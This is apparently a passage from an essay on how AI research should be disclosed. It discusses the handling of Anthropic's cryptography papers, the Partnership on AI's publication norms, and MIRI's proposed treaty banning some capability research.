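Anthropic's harmless lattice papers caused much of the alarm, as speculation grew for days before they came out. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi dates one cause of the speculation to Wednesday 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI laboratories were almost certainly holding back cryptographic "bombshells". The Tech Portal instead mentions a Friday post about a coming breakthrough that would not endanger systems in use. The descriptions differ enough that Aaronson may have written twice.

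That Sunday, an Anthropic engineer linked to the review group's new website, which set off more guessing. The same day Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had received a briefing, posted a hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a fingerprint that a program computes from a text. It is hard to work out the text from the hash, but anyone can guess a text and check whether its hash matches. Adding a long random string to the text before computing the hash makes such guessing practically impossible. Hoskinson had not added one, and someone recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning.

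Google had handled a similar problem much better that spring. Its researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer resources. Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* describes how they published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that a result exists without revealing how it works. This is useful for a claim precise enough for a program to check, but it would be much harder to do for a claim such as "this training method makes models better at fraud".

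After Anthropic published its papers, several people complained that it should never have withheld them. The mathematician Elliot Glazer argued that the result hadn't needed a confidential disclosure and that the secrecy had caused unnecessary panic. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why people like him had been left to reassure the public. Anthropic had published two earlier results in July, one on a signature scheme that nobody used yet and one on a weakened version of a standard cipher, and said then that no working software would have to change.

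The confidential fortnight was useful because it gave the review group time to study the papers, so readers got an independent assessment on the same day as the results. Some advance warning to experts therefore seems reasonable even for a harmless paper, because its author may not be the best judge of whether it is harmless. But Anthropic could have calmed people sooner with one sentence saying that no system in use was at risk. Aaronson and Kobeissi both said so before the company did.

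The review group urged AI companies to share which attacks they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent. This would be more useful than a decision about each paper. A list of failed attacks gives defenders evidence about which systems to trust, though it also helps attackers avoid repeating those failures.

### Voluntary norms

Intelligence agencies have no involvement in most AI research, so researchers have to judge the risks themselves. In May 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and universities, published six recommendations on responsible publication. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work and routinely discuss its possible harms. It asked heads of laboratories to consider these harms early in a project and praise people who pointed them out. It also asked conferences to consider possible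 harms in peer review and send risky papers to a separate group of reviewers.

Early review is a good idea because a laboratory can still change a project before anyone's career depends on the result. A separate panel could also know more about misuse than the two or three specialists who check whether an experiment is sound.

But many authors post a preprint before conference reviewers have finished, and the GPT-2 case shows how quickly students can copy a method from a preprint. Conferences also have no power over blogs or Reddit, where three of the four widely used methods traced earlier began. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to write about the broader impact of their work. It replaced the separate statement with a checklist the following year, but authors can complete either without changing what they publish.

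Another objection to voluntary norms is that researchers are poor at predicting how others will use a general method. Su Jianlin could hardly have listed the harmful uses of a better way to encode word order. Such norms are more promising for papers with an obvious route to misuse, and for large laboratories whose managers can enforce them.

### A treaty against some AI research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, wants governments to go much further. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would commit countries to banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring large collections of chips. They would also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper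 to train, or that would help someone evade inspectors.

The two bans belong together because better methods would gradually undermine a limit on computing. Mertens and colleagues estimated that shared progress makes a given amount of computing 7.5 times as effective in about two and a half years. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would do the work of 7.5 × 10^24 after about two and a half years and 5.6 × 10^25 after about five. A limit fixed at 10^24 would then permit models trained with more than fifty times the effective computing originally intended.

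Inspectors would find the research ban much harder to enforce than the limit on computing. A data centre needs power and thousands of chips. The contest that made Muon known needed eight chips for a few minutes, and a researcher can work out a new formula on paper. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the proposed limit, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter for each training token. The limit would therefore have stopped Moonshot from learning what it did about Muon at that size, even if inspectors had never caught Muon's inventors.

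In the United States, the ban would also face the constitutional objection raised in the *Progressive* case, which ended before a higher court ruled on it. Secrecy would be harder to justify for AI methods than for bomb designs, because hospitals, banks and universities use AI methods every day. Officials would have to decide which efficiency research the ban covered, and they might stop safety research that depends on the same techniques. The treaty also couldn't undo earlier publication, and a country that refused to sign could build on the published work.

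MIRI's researchers propose a worldwide ban on studying general training methods, despite its serious drawbacks, because they think the alternative is probably extinction. If the only danger were ordinary misuse, such as fraud, the ban would do more harm than the crimes it prevented.
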